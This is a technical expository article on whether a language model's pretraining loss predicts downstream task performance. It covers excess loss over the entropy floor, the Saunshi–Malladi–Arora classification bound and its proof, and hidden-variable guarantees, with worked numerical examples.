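# Pretraining loss as a guide to downstream performance in language models

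## The claim that links pretraining loss to downstream tasks

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, a training algorithm runs the program over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts hidden or upcoming words better. Later stages adapt the model to uses such as answering questions, sorting documents or writing code. Researchers call any use other than predicting the training text a downstream task.

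Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the words of text it has not seen. Developers commonly take a lower loss as a sign that the model will also do better on downstream tasks. But the loss is an average over all the words, most of which have nothing to do with any particular task, so this inference needs an argument.

### Loss and perplexity

In next-token prediction, the model reads a passage from left to right and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Theoretical papers mostly use words instead, which makes little difference to the argument. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example "The food was", after which a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". In masked-token prediction, the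 trainer hides some tokens in a passage, and the model fills them in from the text on both sides.

The loss on a single word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. For next-token prediction over N words, the loss is the average

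L = −(1/N) Σ log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

where q is the model's probability for word wᵢ given the words before it. Information theorists call this quantity cross-entropy. What counts is its value on held-out text, meaning text kept back from training. Where the corpus is so large that the model sees each passage only once or a few times, the loss on the training text is almost the same, and some studies report that instead.

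Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Neither number is a fair way to compare models that split text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. To compare such models, researchers convert the total loss to bits and divide it by the number of bytes in the text. A loss of 2.0 nats per token comes to 0.72 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes on average, and to 0.58 if it covers five.

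### The entropy floor and excess loss

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, since writers have choices. Suppose that after some passage the true probability of each next word w, over all the people who might have written it, is p(w), and the model's is q(w). The expected loss at that point is the sum of p(w) log(1/q(w)) over all words. Since 1/q equals 1/p times p/q, the sum splits in two:

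Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next word, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is never negative, which follows from substituting q/p for x in the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If writers choose evenly between two words and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected loss is 0.916 nats, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is divergence.

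Averaged over all the passages in the text, the loss equals the entropy floor plus the excess loss, which the theorems write as ε. The same split holds for masked-token prediction, but the floor is different because the words on both sides of the masked token narrow the choice.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model's mistakes on tasks show up in its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the entropy of the text. They illustrate this with an old test sentence, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader asked who feared violence is certain it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, on the answer, all of it excess.

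A small fall in loss can therefore matter. Suppose the floor is 1.6 nats, close to the value that Arora and Goyal quote from a fit to the Chinchilla family of models, and the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. The loss drops by only 5 per cent, but the excess over the floor, which is all that any model could still gain, drops by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. This result depends heavily on the assumed floor. The same step would remove half of the excess if the floor were 1.8, and a tenth if it were 1.0.

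Nobody knows the floor for natural text. It cannot be calculated from the corpus, which contains only one of the continuations that writers might have chosen for each passage. A model's loss gives only an upper bound. Claude Shannon estimated the floor by having people guess the next character of a text, and took the results to suggest that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models in place of people and found that on web text the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though on poems it seemed to level off. Estimates fitted to training runs are also unreliable. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the floor to several independent samples of runs, they got widely different values.

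We can compare two models on the same held-out text without knowing the floor, because it is the same constant in both losses. If one model's loss is lower by 0.1, its excess over the floor is also lower by 0.1. Not knowing the floor matters when we judge how large an improvement is, or whether a model is close enough to the floor for a theorem to imply anything about it.

### Ways of scoring a downstream task

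Researchers measure downstream performance in four main ways, which differ in how much they change the model first.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The tester writes the task as text and looks at how the model continues it. To decide whether a film review is favourable, for instance, Saunshi and colleagues suggest adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". Many multiple-choice benchmarks similarly count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

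A linear probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a model's representations of text, the vectors of numbers that the model computes before it predicts a word. The tester keeps the model's weights fixed, so the probe's score shows how much of the information the task needs is already in the vectors in an easily usable form. Fine-tuning continues to train the weights on examples of the task. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, used both methods on models they had pretrained by masked-token prediction on molecules written as strings of symbols.

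Post-training covers everything that happens after pretraining. For current models, it usually means fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and an algorithm reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this whole sequence in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on worked puzzles, and then rewarded them only when they found every move of a puzzle's solution. The more training a model gets between pretraining and the test, the more factors besides pretraining loss could affect its score.

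### How loss became the yardstick

The use of pretraining loss as a guide to downstream performance owes much to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights, and measured performance mainly by the loss. It fell along smooth power laws as they added weights, data or computation; doubling the number of weights, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Developers could now forecast the loss of a large model from small ones, which they could not do for most other measures. Kaplan and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a lower loss would bring better results on language tasks, but they suggested that the loss's distance from its floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. Later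 that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gave some support to that idea. As Henighan and colleagues enlarged their image models, the pretraining loss levelled off near its estimated floor, while accuracy at classifying pictures after fine-tuning kept improving.

Developers still rely on the loss, partly because they have nothing better at small scale. It needs no labelled examples, and it changes smoothly where benchmark scores fluctuate or stay flat. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025) compared model designs in short runs of 4 billion tokens and used perplexity because no benchmark showed any sign of learning. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) to the next, especially for small models. Lourie and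 colleagues go furthest, recommending that developers choose between model designs by loss alone, provided all the models trained on the same data. They cite evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Lower loss means better downstream performance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

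1. The guarantee: if a model's loss is close enough to the entropy floor, its error on the downstream task is small.
2. The ranking claim: of two models, the one with the lower loss does better on the task.
3. The curve claim: the loss predicts the downstream score through a fixed curve, whatever the size of the model or the way it was trained.

The guarantee is the claim that mathematicians can prove, and Saunshi and colleagues gave the first such proof for language models, covering text classification. It sets an upper limit on a model's error but doesn't determine how far below that limit the error will be. Suppose a theorem limits model A's error to 20 per cent and limits the error of model B, which has a higher loss, to 30 per cent. If A's actual error is 15 per cent and B's is 10 per cent, the theorem is correct about both models, but the ranking claim is false because the model with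 the higher loss performs better.

Anyone choosing between two designs by their pretraining loss relies on the ranking claim, which tends to hold on average and to fail in close comparisons. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every altered training recipe had a lower loss than the baseline and beat its mean accuracy of 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks, but the recipe with the lowest loss came second in accuracy.

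The curve claim is stronger than the ranking claim in that it requires models with equal loss to have equal scores, but weaker in that it allows the curve to have a flat stretch. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights fell on the same curve, and that on four of the benchmarks all of them scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Above that point a lower loss did not raise scores, so the ranking claim failed there while the curve claim held. The curve also seems to depend mainly on the pretraining data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that changing the model's architecture or size hardly changed the relation between pretraining loss and loss on downstream tasks, while changing the pretraining text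 changed it substantially.

### What would strain it

Three kinds of observation would tell against the link, and researchers have reported all of them.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss can score differently on downstream tasks, especially when the loss is already near its optimum. For instance, larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. These results contradict the curve claim. They don't strictly contradict the ranking claim, because it doesn't cover models with equal loss.

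Scores can also rise when the loss does not fall. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter next-token model trained on 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its held-out loss began to rise, as expected with overfitting, but its benchmark results kept improving. The proposed explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the highest probability. The model gave lower probability to both right and wrong answers over time, but the probability of wrong answers fell more, so the gap widened. Both the ranking claim and the curve claim fail here, at least for checkpoints of a single run on repeated data.

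The most awkward case is a model with lower loss but worse downstream scores, because a developer who chooses by loss then picks the wrong model. When Sagawa and Kojima pretrained a chemical model for longer, its loss kept falling, but its linear-probe results tended to get worse on 26 of their 36 tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar case for a model trained on ordinary text. The model reached a loss of 2.609 with weak weight decay, a training setting that pulls the weights towards zero, and 2.621 with stronger decay. The version with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning, despite its higher loss.

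None of this contradicts the guarantee. The guarantee sets only an upper bound on error, which allows for ties, reversals and late improvements, and the bound is looser when the excess loss is larger. A counterexample would be a model whose excess loss is known to be tiny but which still fails a task the theorem covers. This is very hard to show on natural text, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on which tasks it covers and how quickly the bound falls as the excess loss shrinks.

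## The bound from next-word loss to classification error

Saunshi and colleagues proved the guarantee for text classification, using models that read from left to right and predict the next word. They linked the loss to classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, by treating many of these tasks as predictions of how a text would continue.

### Classifying a text by continuing it

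Suppose the words "This movie is" follow a film review. A reader who understood the review would expect "great" or "wonderful" next if the reviewer enjoyed the film, and "dull" or "terrible" if not. The correct next-word probabilities therefore show whether the review is favourable, so a model that has learned them can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones without having been given any labels.

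Comparing the probabilities of just two opposite words, as a tester might when prompting, throws away most of the evidence, since a reviewer can show approval in hundreds of ways. A better classifier gives every word w in the vocabulary a weight v(w), positive if the word suggests a favourable review, negative if it suggests an unfavourable one and zero if it suggests neither. It then adds up the weights in proportion to the probabilities:

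score(s) = Σ v(w) p(w|s).

Here s is the review together with the added phrase, and p(w|s) is the true probability that w comes next. A positive score means "favourable". For example, if words of praise have weight 2 and words of complaint have weight −2, and the next word is praise with probability 0.45 and complaint with probability 0.05, the score is 2 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.8. The other half of the probability is on words such as "a" and "about", which don't affect the score.

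Some classification tasks do not have this form. For example, the next word hardly depends on whether a review contains an even number of words, so no choice of weights would help classify reviews by that property.

### Natural tasks

To turn the idea into a theorem, Saunshi and colleagues needed to measure how well the true next-word probabilities solve a task. They allow any loss function that changes by at most one unit when the score changes by one unit. A common example is the hinge loss. If the correct label y is +1 for favourable and −1 for unfavourable, the hinge loss of a score z is

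ℓ(z, y) = max(0, 1 − y·z).

A score of 0.8 has a hinge loss of 0.2 on a favourable review and 1.8 on an unfavourable one. A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. Any score with the wrong sign has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is at least the share of texts the classifier gets wrong.

A task is (τ, B)-natural if some weights v, none larger than B in absolute value, can be applied to the true next-word probabilities to give a score with an average hinge loss of at most τ. Whether a task is natural depends on the task and the language, not on any model.

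τ measures how much of the task the next word leaves unsolved. The limit B on the weights matters just as much, because without it we could call almost any task natural by choosing weights large enough to amplify tiny differences in probability. Those weights would also amplify tiny errors in a model's probabilities, so a low pretraining loss would no longer guarantee a low classification error.

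Saunshi and colleagues also worked out what values of τ and B to expect when some words in the vocabulary indicate the label. Under suitable conditions, τ is at most four times the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and B is one divided by the total probability of the indicative words. A short calculation shows where the two values come from. Suppose that the indicative words have total probability α after every text, and that they divide between praise and complaint in the same proportion as the labels do. If a text like this one is favourable with probability η, praise then has probability αη and complaint α(1 − η). With weights of 1/α and −1/α, the score is η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1. The expected hinge loss is

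η(2 − 2η) + (1 − η)(2η) = 4η(1 − η),

which is at most four times the smaller of η and 1 − η. That smaller number is the chance that even the best classifier gets this text wrong.

B = 2 means that half the probability falls on words that reveal the label, which is an optimistic assumption. If only a tenth does, B is 10. Adding "This movie is" to the end of a review helps partly because it steers the next word towards an opinion. Without the phrase, the text could continue in almost any way, and the weights would have to be larger to compensate.

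### The theorem

Let q(w|s) be the probability that a model gives to the next word w after the text s, and suppose that its pretraining loss is within ε of the entropy floor. Theorem 4.1 of Saunshi and colleagues states that for any (τ, B)-natural task,

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The classification loss on the left is the average loss, over the task's texts, of a linear classifier that takes the model's next-word probabilities as input. On the right, τ and B describe the task, while the excess loss ε describes the model and is the only one of the three that pretraining can reduce.

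The last symbol, γ, connects the text of the corpus with the text of the task. It is the largest number, at most 1, for which

p_corpus(s) ≥ γ · p_task(s)

for every text s. If a tenth of the corpus consists of texts like those in the task, in the same proportions, then γ is at least 0.1. If the task includes even one text that could never occur in the corpus, γ is zero and the bound is infinite. This is reasonable, as the pretraining loss contains no information about how a model behaves on text that never counted towards it. What γ means for the mixed collections of web pages, books and code on which developers train real models is a separate and harder problem.

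Adding a phrase such as "This movie is" to the end of each review can lower both B and γ. It can lower B by concentrating the next word on opinions, which tightens the bound. But reviews that end in the phrase may be rarer in the corpus, which lowers γ and loosens the bound. The second term of the bound depends on B divided by the square root of γ. A phrase that raises the probability of indicative words from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts B from 10 to 2, so it improves this term unless it also makes γ more than 25 times smaller.

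The theorem has two limits that the formula doesn't show. First, it applies to the best weights for the classifier, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled examples, which adds error. For linear probes, Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, separates this error from the excess error inherited from pretraining. More pretraining can reduce only the inherited part. Second, the theorem concerns a single next word, so it doesn't cover tasks whose answers run to a sentence or more. Later theory has moved towards longer text. For instance, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that minimising next-token loss leads to models statistically indistinguishable from the training distribution.

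### The proof in three steps

The proof follows the error from the classifier's score back to the pretraining loss. Choose the weights v that make the task natural, and keep them when the true probabilities p are replaced by the model's probabilities q. The score on a text s then changes by

D(s) = Σ v(w) [q(w|s) − p(w|s)].

Everything depends on how large D(s) is on average.

**From classification loss to score error.** When a score changes by some amount, the hinge loss changes by at most that amount. (Mathematicians say that the function is 1-Lipschitz.) With the true probabilities the average loss is at most τ, so with the model's probabilities it is at most τ plus the average of |D(s)| over the texts of the task. By Jensen's inequality, the average of |D(s)| is never larger than the square root of the average of D(s)². For example, the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, while the square root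 of the average of their squares is about 0.71. This gives

classification loss ≤ τ + √(average of D² over the task).

**From the task to the corpus.** The pretraining loss is an average over the corpus, so the proof must replace one average with the other. Every text is at least γ times as probable in the corpus as in the task, and D² is never negative. It follows that

average of D² over the task ≤ (1/γ) × average of D² over the corpus.

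This step allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on the kind of text the task uses.

**From the corpus to the pretraining loss.** No weight is larger than B, so |D(s)| is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between q and p over all words. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2KL(s)), where KL(s) is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's after the text s. Therefore D(s)² ≤ 2B² · KL(s). The loss is the entropy plus the average of KL(s) over the corpus, so that average is the excess loss, ε. The corpus average of D(s)² is then at most 2B²ε, and substituting this into the previous two steps gives τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

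The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, and a cleverer proof could not remove it in general. Suppose that the true probabilities of two words are 0.5 each and the model's are 0.55 and 0.45. The absolute differences add up to 0.1. The divergence, which is the increase in loss, is only 0.00503 nats, and √(2 × 0.00503) is 0.1003, so the inequality is almost exact here. The theorem requires such small values of ε because small errors in probability raise the pretraining loss very little, while a classifier with large weights magnifies them.

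### How small the excess loss must be

In a fairly favourable case, τ = 0.05, B = 2 and γ = 0.1, so the true next-word probabilities almost solve the task, half of the probability falls on indicative words, and a tenth of the corpus resembles the task. For an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the second term is √(2 × 4 × 0.01/0.1) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and the bound is 0.94.

| Excess loss ε (nats) | Second term | Bound on the hinge loss |
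|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 | 5.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.0025 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.000125 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A classifier that ignores the text and outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a bound of 0.94 guarantees almost nothing. It is also useless as a bound on the share of wrong answers, because tossing a coin gets only half of the reviews wrong. The bound falls to 0.5 only at an excess loss of about 0.0025 nats. The second term falls to 0.1 only at 0.000125 nats, when the model's perplexity is within about one part in 8,000 of the lowest possible value. If B were 10 instead of 2, the excess loss would have to be 25 times smaller for the second term to reach 0.1.

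The first row uses an excess of 0.4, which corresponds to a loss of 2.0 if the entropy floor is 1.6. The resulting bound of 5.71 is far above any hinge loss a sensible classifier would produce, so the number has no practical use for models that far from the floor.

Such models may still classify well. The proof pessimistically assumes that all the model's errors fall on the task's kind of text, and that within each text they fall on the words with the largest weights and push the score in the wrong direction. A real model's errors are probably spread much more widely, over names, dates and turns of phrase that have no bearing on the task, in which case D(s) is far smaller than the bound allows. The loss doesn't show where the errors are, so any argument based on the loss alone has to cover the worst case.

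The shape of the bound is still useful. As the loss approaches its floor, the bound falls towards τ. Its second term is proportional to the square root of the excess loss ε, so halving that term requires cutting ε to a quarter. To look for this shape, Saunshi and colleagues took checkpoints from a single training run, measured each one's classification loss on a sentiment task, and fitted a square-root curve relating it to the pretraining loss. This is a modest test, because the curve needs a value for the floor, and many other rising curves would look similar over the limited range of losses in a single run.

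### The version for real models

Theorem 4.1 treats a model as a list of probabilities and leaves open how the model computes them. Real language models are more restricted. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Saunshi and colleagues used for their experiments, turns a text s into a representation f(s), which in the smallest version is a vector of 768 numbers. It also has an embedding φ(w) for each word, a vector of the same length that it learns in training. The probability of a word depends on how well the two vectors match:

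q(w|s) = exp(f(s)·φ(w)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ exp(f(s)·φ(w)).

The sum Z(s) runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is the softmax function.

The restriction causes two problems for Theorem 4.1. First, with only 768 numbers per text, the model may not be able to match the true distribution over 50,000 tokens, however long it trains. Its excess loss would then stay well above zero, and the bound would never become small. Second, people apply linear probes to the vector of 768 numbers, not to the 50,000 probabilities.

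Theorem 4.2 addresses both. It uses the average embedding of the next word, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

m(s) = Σ q(w|s) φ(w).

Saunshi and colleagues call these numbers the conditional mean features. If most of the probability after a review falls on words of praise, m(s) lies near the embeddings of words of praise. Now suppose that the weight of each word is a linear function of its embedding, v(w) = λ·φ(w) for some vector λ. The score is then

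Σ v(w) q(w|s) = λ·m(s),

which means that a linear classifier on the 768 conditional mean features does the work of one on all 50,000 probabilities. The price is that we can no longer choose the weights freely. Words with similar embeddings must have similar weights, which is harmless for "great" and "wonderful" but could hurt a task that depends on a distinction the embeddings don't make.

A task is (τ, B)-natural with respect to the embeddings if weights of this restricted kind solve it with a loss of at most τ. For such tasks, Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound, τ + √(2B²ε/γ), on the loss of a linear classifier that uses the conditional mean features. Here, however, ε is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any representation could reach with the same embeddings. This minimum is higher than the entropy, so ε is smaller for the same model, but τ stays the same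 or grows because there are fewer weights to choose from.

Pinsker's inequality no longer suffices for the third step of the proof, because the divergence from the true distribution includes a part that the model cannot remove. The replacement starts from the case where the representation is as good as the embeddings allow. As a function of the vector f(s), the expected loss on the word after s has gradient m(s) − m*(s), where m*(s) is the average embedding under the true probabilities. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the two averages are equal there. A model with the best possible representation therefore gets the average embedding right even where it gets the individual probabilities wrong, and the classifier uses only the average.

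If the representation is not quite the best, the error is still limited. Suppose that the score is off by D = λ·(m(s) − m*(s)). Move the representation a distance t in the direction −λ. To first order the loss falls by tD. The curvature of the loss in this direction is the variance of the weights v(w) under the model's probabilities, which is at most B² because the weights all lie between −B and B. The loss after the move is therefore at most

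old loss − tD + t²B²/2.

Choosing t = D/B² lowers the loss on this text by at least D²/(2B²). The loss cannot fall by more than its distance from the minimum, which we call ε(s), so D² ≤ 2B²ε(s). This is the same inequality as before with a smaller quantity on the right. The other two steps of the proof stay the same.

### From conditional means to the model's own features

Hardly anyone uses conditional mean features in practice. A linear probe normally takes the representation f(s) itself, and so the theorem needs one more link to cover it. Saunshi and colleagues supply the link with an assumption about Z(s), the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The conditional mean m(s) is the gradient of log Z with respect to f(s). If log Z happens to be a quadratic function of f(s), its gradient is linear, and then

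m(s) = A f(s) + b

for some fixed matrix A and vector b. Any linear classifier on the conditional mean features is then also a linear classifier on f(s), and the bound applies to the model's own representation.

There is some reason to expect a quadratic. If the vocabulary's word embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the average of exp(f·φ(w)) over the words would be close to exp(f·μ + ½ fᵀΣf), whose logarithm is quadratic in f. Real word embeddings are only roughly Gaussian. For example, common words tend to lie apart from rare ones.

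On GPT-2, Saunshi and colleagues fitted the linear function of f(s) that best predicts the conditional mean features. It left shares of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.18 unexplained in their three measurements. A linear map thus captures most of the conditional mean features, but the unexplained part is far too large for a bound sensitive to errors of a few hundredths to carry over to f(s). A strict proof for f(s) would need to add that part as a further error term, magnified by the classifier's weights.

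Saunshi and colleagues also designed a different training objective that avoids the assumption. It drops the softmax, lets f(s)·φ(w) stand directly for the probability of the word, and minimises the squared error:

average of −f(s)·φ(w) + ½ Σ (f(s)·φ(w′))²,

where w is the actual next word and the sum runs over every word w′ in the vocabulary. For fixed embeddings, the best f(s) is exactly a linear function of the true average embedding m*(s), as one can check by setting the gradient to zero. The guarantee then covers the model's own representation without any condition on Z(s). The new objective did well on some classification tasks. Its main interest here is that it shows which feature of ordinary pretraining makes the last link of the argument difficult.

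### What GPT-2's features could do

The theorem covers the conditional mean features, and the assumption covers f(s) only approximately. Saunshi and colleagues trained linear probes on both to see which works better. One task was to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative, and another was to sort news items from AG News into four topics.

GPT-2's own representation reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the film reviews, against about 83 per cent for the conditional mean features. On the news items, the figures were about 91 and 85 per cent. Adding a phrase suited to the task at the end of each text raised the accuracy of the conditional mean features to about 87 and 88 per cent, and narrowed the gap to the model's own representation on both tasks. This would be expected if the phrase makes the next word more likely to be one that reveals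 the label.

They also tested the idea of sentence completion more directly, by training a linear classifier on only GPT-2's probabilities for a few dozen words chosen for their relevance to the task. It classified the film reviews about as accurately as the classifier that used all the conditional mean features. Much of what next-word prediction contributes to this task therefore seems to lie in a small set of indicative words, as the definition of a natural task supposes.

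Theorem 4.2 does not explain why f(s) gave the better result. If the linear relation m(s) = A f(s) + b held exactly, any classifier on m(s) could be converted into an equivalent classifier on f(s), so f(s) would do at least as well, and a small advantage would be no surprise. But the relation leaves between a fifth and two fifths of m(s) unexplained, so the conversion would lose something, yet the classifiers on f(s) did better by several points. The representation f(s) must contain useful information in an easily accessible form that m(s), the average embedding of the next word, does not. Saunshi and colleagues noted the gap and left the explanation open.

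One possible source is information that helps the model predict later words, not just the next one. A model reading a long review keeps track of such information, and some of it may help to classify the text. The model's design and training algorithm may also play a part. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* criticises analyses of this kind for treating the model as a black box, and reports a related result for models that fill in masked words. On artificial text, a linear probe on the true probabilities of the masked word, which contain no error, did worse than one on a trained model's features. Those probabilities play the same role as next-word probabilities in the natural-task assumption.

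In Wang's more general account of the difficulty, a whole class of pairs of representations and embeddings predict tokens equally well, so token prediction does not determine a single representation. A theorem that uses only the model's loss must therefore hold even for the pair in that class that is least useful for the downstream task.

### Why a guarantee does not rank two models

The bound shrinks with ε, but a model with lower loss can still classify worse. An invented example shows how next-word probabilities can cause this.

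Suppose that each review is followed by "This movie is" and that only four words can come next: "good", "bad", "long" and "short". Half of the reviews are favourable. After a favourable review, the true probabilities are 0.40 for "good" and 0.10 for "bad". After an unfavourable one, they are 0.10 for "good" and 0.40 for "bad". "Long" and "short" each have a probability of 0.25 in both cases. One model predicts the correct probabilities for "good" and "bad" but the wrong ones for "long" and "short". The other gives all four words the same probability after every review.

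| | good | bad | long | short | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, after a favourable review | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Length-blind model, same review | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.255 |
| Opinion-blind model, same review | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.096 |

The opinion-blind model has a much lower loss than the length-blind model, but it is useless for the task because it produces the same numbers after every review. The length-blind model separates favourable from unfavourable reviews perfectly.

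Theorem 4.1 holds for both models. With weights of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and 0 for all other words, the true probabilities give a score of 0.6 or −0.6, so the task is natural with τ = 0.4 and B = 2. If the corpus consists entirely of such reviews, γ = 1. The bound is then 1.83 for the length-blind model and 1.28 for the opinion-blind model, but their actual hinge losses with these weights are 0.4 and 1, so the model with the lower bound has the higher error.

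A model with a larger excess loss can still do better on the task, because the excess adds up errors on all words, while the task depends on only a few. The larger excess may come from errors on the other words. To prove that one model is better than another, we would need an upper limit on its error that is below a lower limit on the other's, and Theorem 4.1 provides no lower limits.

The theorem limits how much a reversal can raise the hinge loss. Each model's hinge loss lies between zero and its bound, so if both bounds are 0.15, choosing the wrong model can raise the loss by at most 0.15. With τ = 0.05, B = 2 and γ = 0.1, both models must be within 0.000125 nats of the entropy floor for their bounds to be this small. Further from the floor, a developer who prefers the model with the lower pretraining loss is relying on the ranking claim, which needs support from experiments or from stronger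 assumptions about how text is generated.

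## Guarantees when text is produced by hidden variables

Stronger assumptions can describe how text is produced. A reviewer has an opinion before choosing any words, and a customer who writes to a shop wants a refund or an exchange. Readers see only the words and infer the opinion or the wish. Statisticians call such unseen causes hidden or latent variables, and many downstream tasks consist of inferring them. A model that predicts words well must use the information about these causes in the rest of the text, so a classifier may be able to extract them from the model's predictions.

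Saunshi and colleagues assumed that a linear function of the true word probabilities solves the task. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, instead specified a process that generates the text and proved when such a function exists. Their results concern masked-token prediction.

### Working back from words to hidden states

Their simplest process is a hidden Markov model. It moves from one unseen state to the next with fixed probabilities, and at each position it emits a word with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The emission matrix W lists these word probabilities, with one column for each state. Suppose that a writer is either pleased or displeased at each point and uses only two words:

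| | Pleased | Displeased |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the rest of the text makes it 90 per cent likely that the writer is pleased at a masked position, the probability of "good" there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75, and that of "bad" is 0.25. In general,

word probabilities = W × state probabilities,

because the surrounding words affect the masked word only through the hidden state.

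A classifier needs the reverse step, from word probabilities to the probability that the writer is pleased. The probability of "good" rises from 0.3 for a writer who is certainly displeased to 0.8 for one who is certainly pleased, so a value of 0.75 means that the writer is pleased with probability (0.75 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.9. For larger vocabularies, the classifier multiplies the word probabilities by a left inverse of W, a matrix that undoes multiplication by W. This inverse exists exactly when the columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

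Adding a neutral mood breaks this condition. Suppose a neutral writer uses "good" with probability 0.55 and "bad" with probability 0.45, halfway between the other two columns. These word probabilities could come from a writer who is certainly neutral or from one who is equally likely to be pleased or displeased, and no classifier given only the word probabilities can distinguish the two cases. More generally, the condition fails whenever there are more hidden states than words in the vocabulary, and Wei and colleagues expect this to be true of natural text.

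Where the condition holds, their theorem covers every task whose label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the state probabilities just before the first word. To classify a text, one puts a masked position in front of it and reads the model's word probabilities there. The left inverse converts these into state probabilities for the added position. They differ from the probabilities the task needs by a fixed factor for each state, which the classifier's weights can correct for, and by an overall positive factor, which cannot change the sign. A linear classifier on the word probabilities therefore labels every text correctly.

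This is a strong assumption about the link between text and task. The hidden state has to contain everything the label depends on, and the label has to depend on it in this simple way. The theorem does not cover a task such as deciding whether a review contains an even number of words, which is also not one of the natural tasks defined by Saunshi and colleagues.

### How a tiny prediction error can reverse the answer

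The theorem covers only a model whose word probabilities are exactly right. It has no term for excess loss, so it can't be used to predict how the classifier degrades as the loss rises, or which of two imperfect models would do better. Linear independence is also a yes-or-no condition, so columns that barely satisfy it count the same as columns that are very different.

Suppose that mood hardly affects the choice of words:

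| | Pleased | Displeased |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| "bad" | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The columns are still linearly independent, so the mood can still be recovered from a perfect model. But the probability of "good" now differs by only 0.01 between a writer who is certainly pleased and one who is certainly displeased. If the writer is certainly pleased and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.49 instead of the true 0.50, applying the left inverse gives a probability of 1 that the writer is displeased. The error shifts the recovered probability by 1.0 but adds only about 0.0002 nats of excess loss. In the first example, an error of 0.01 shifts the recovered probability by just 0.02.

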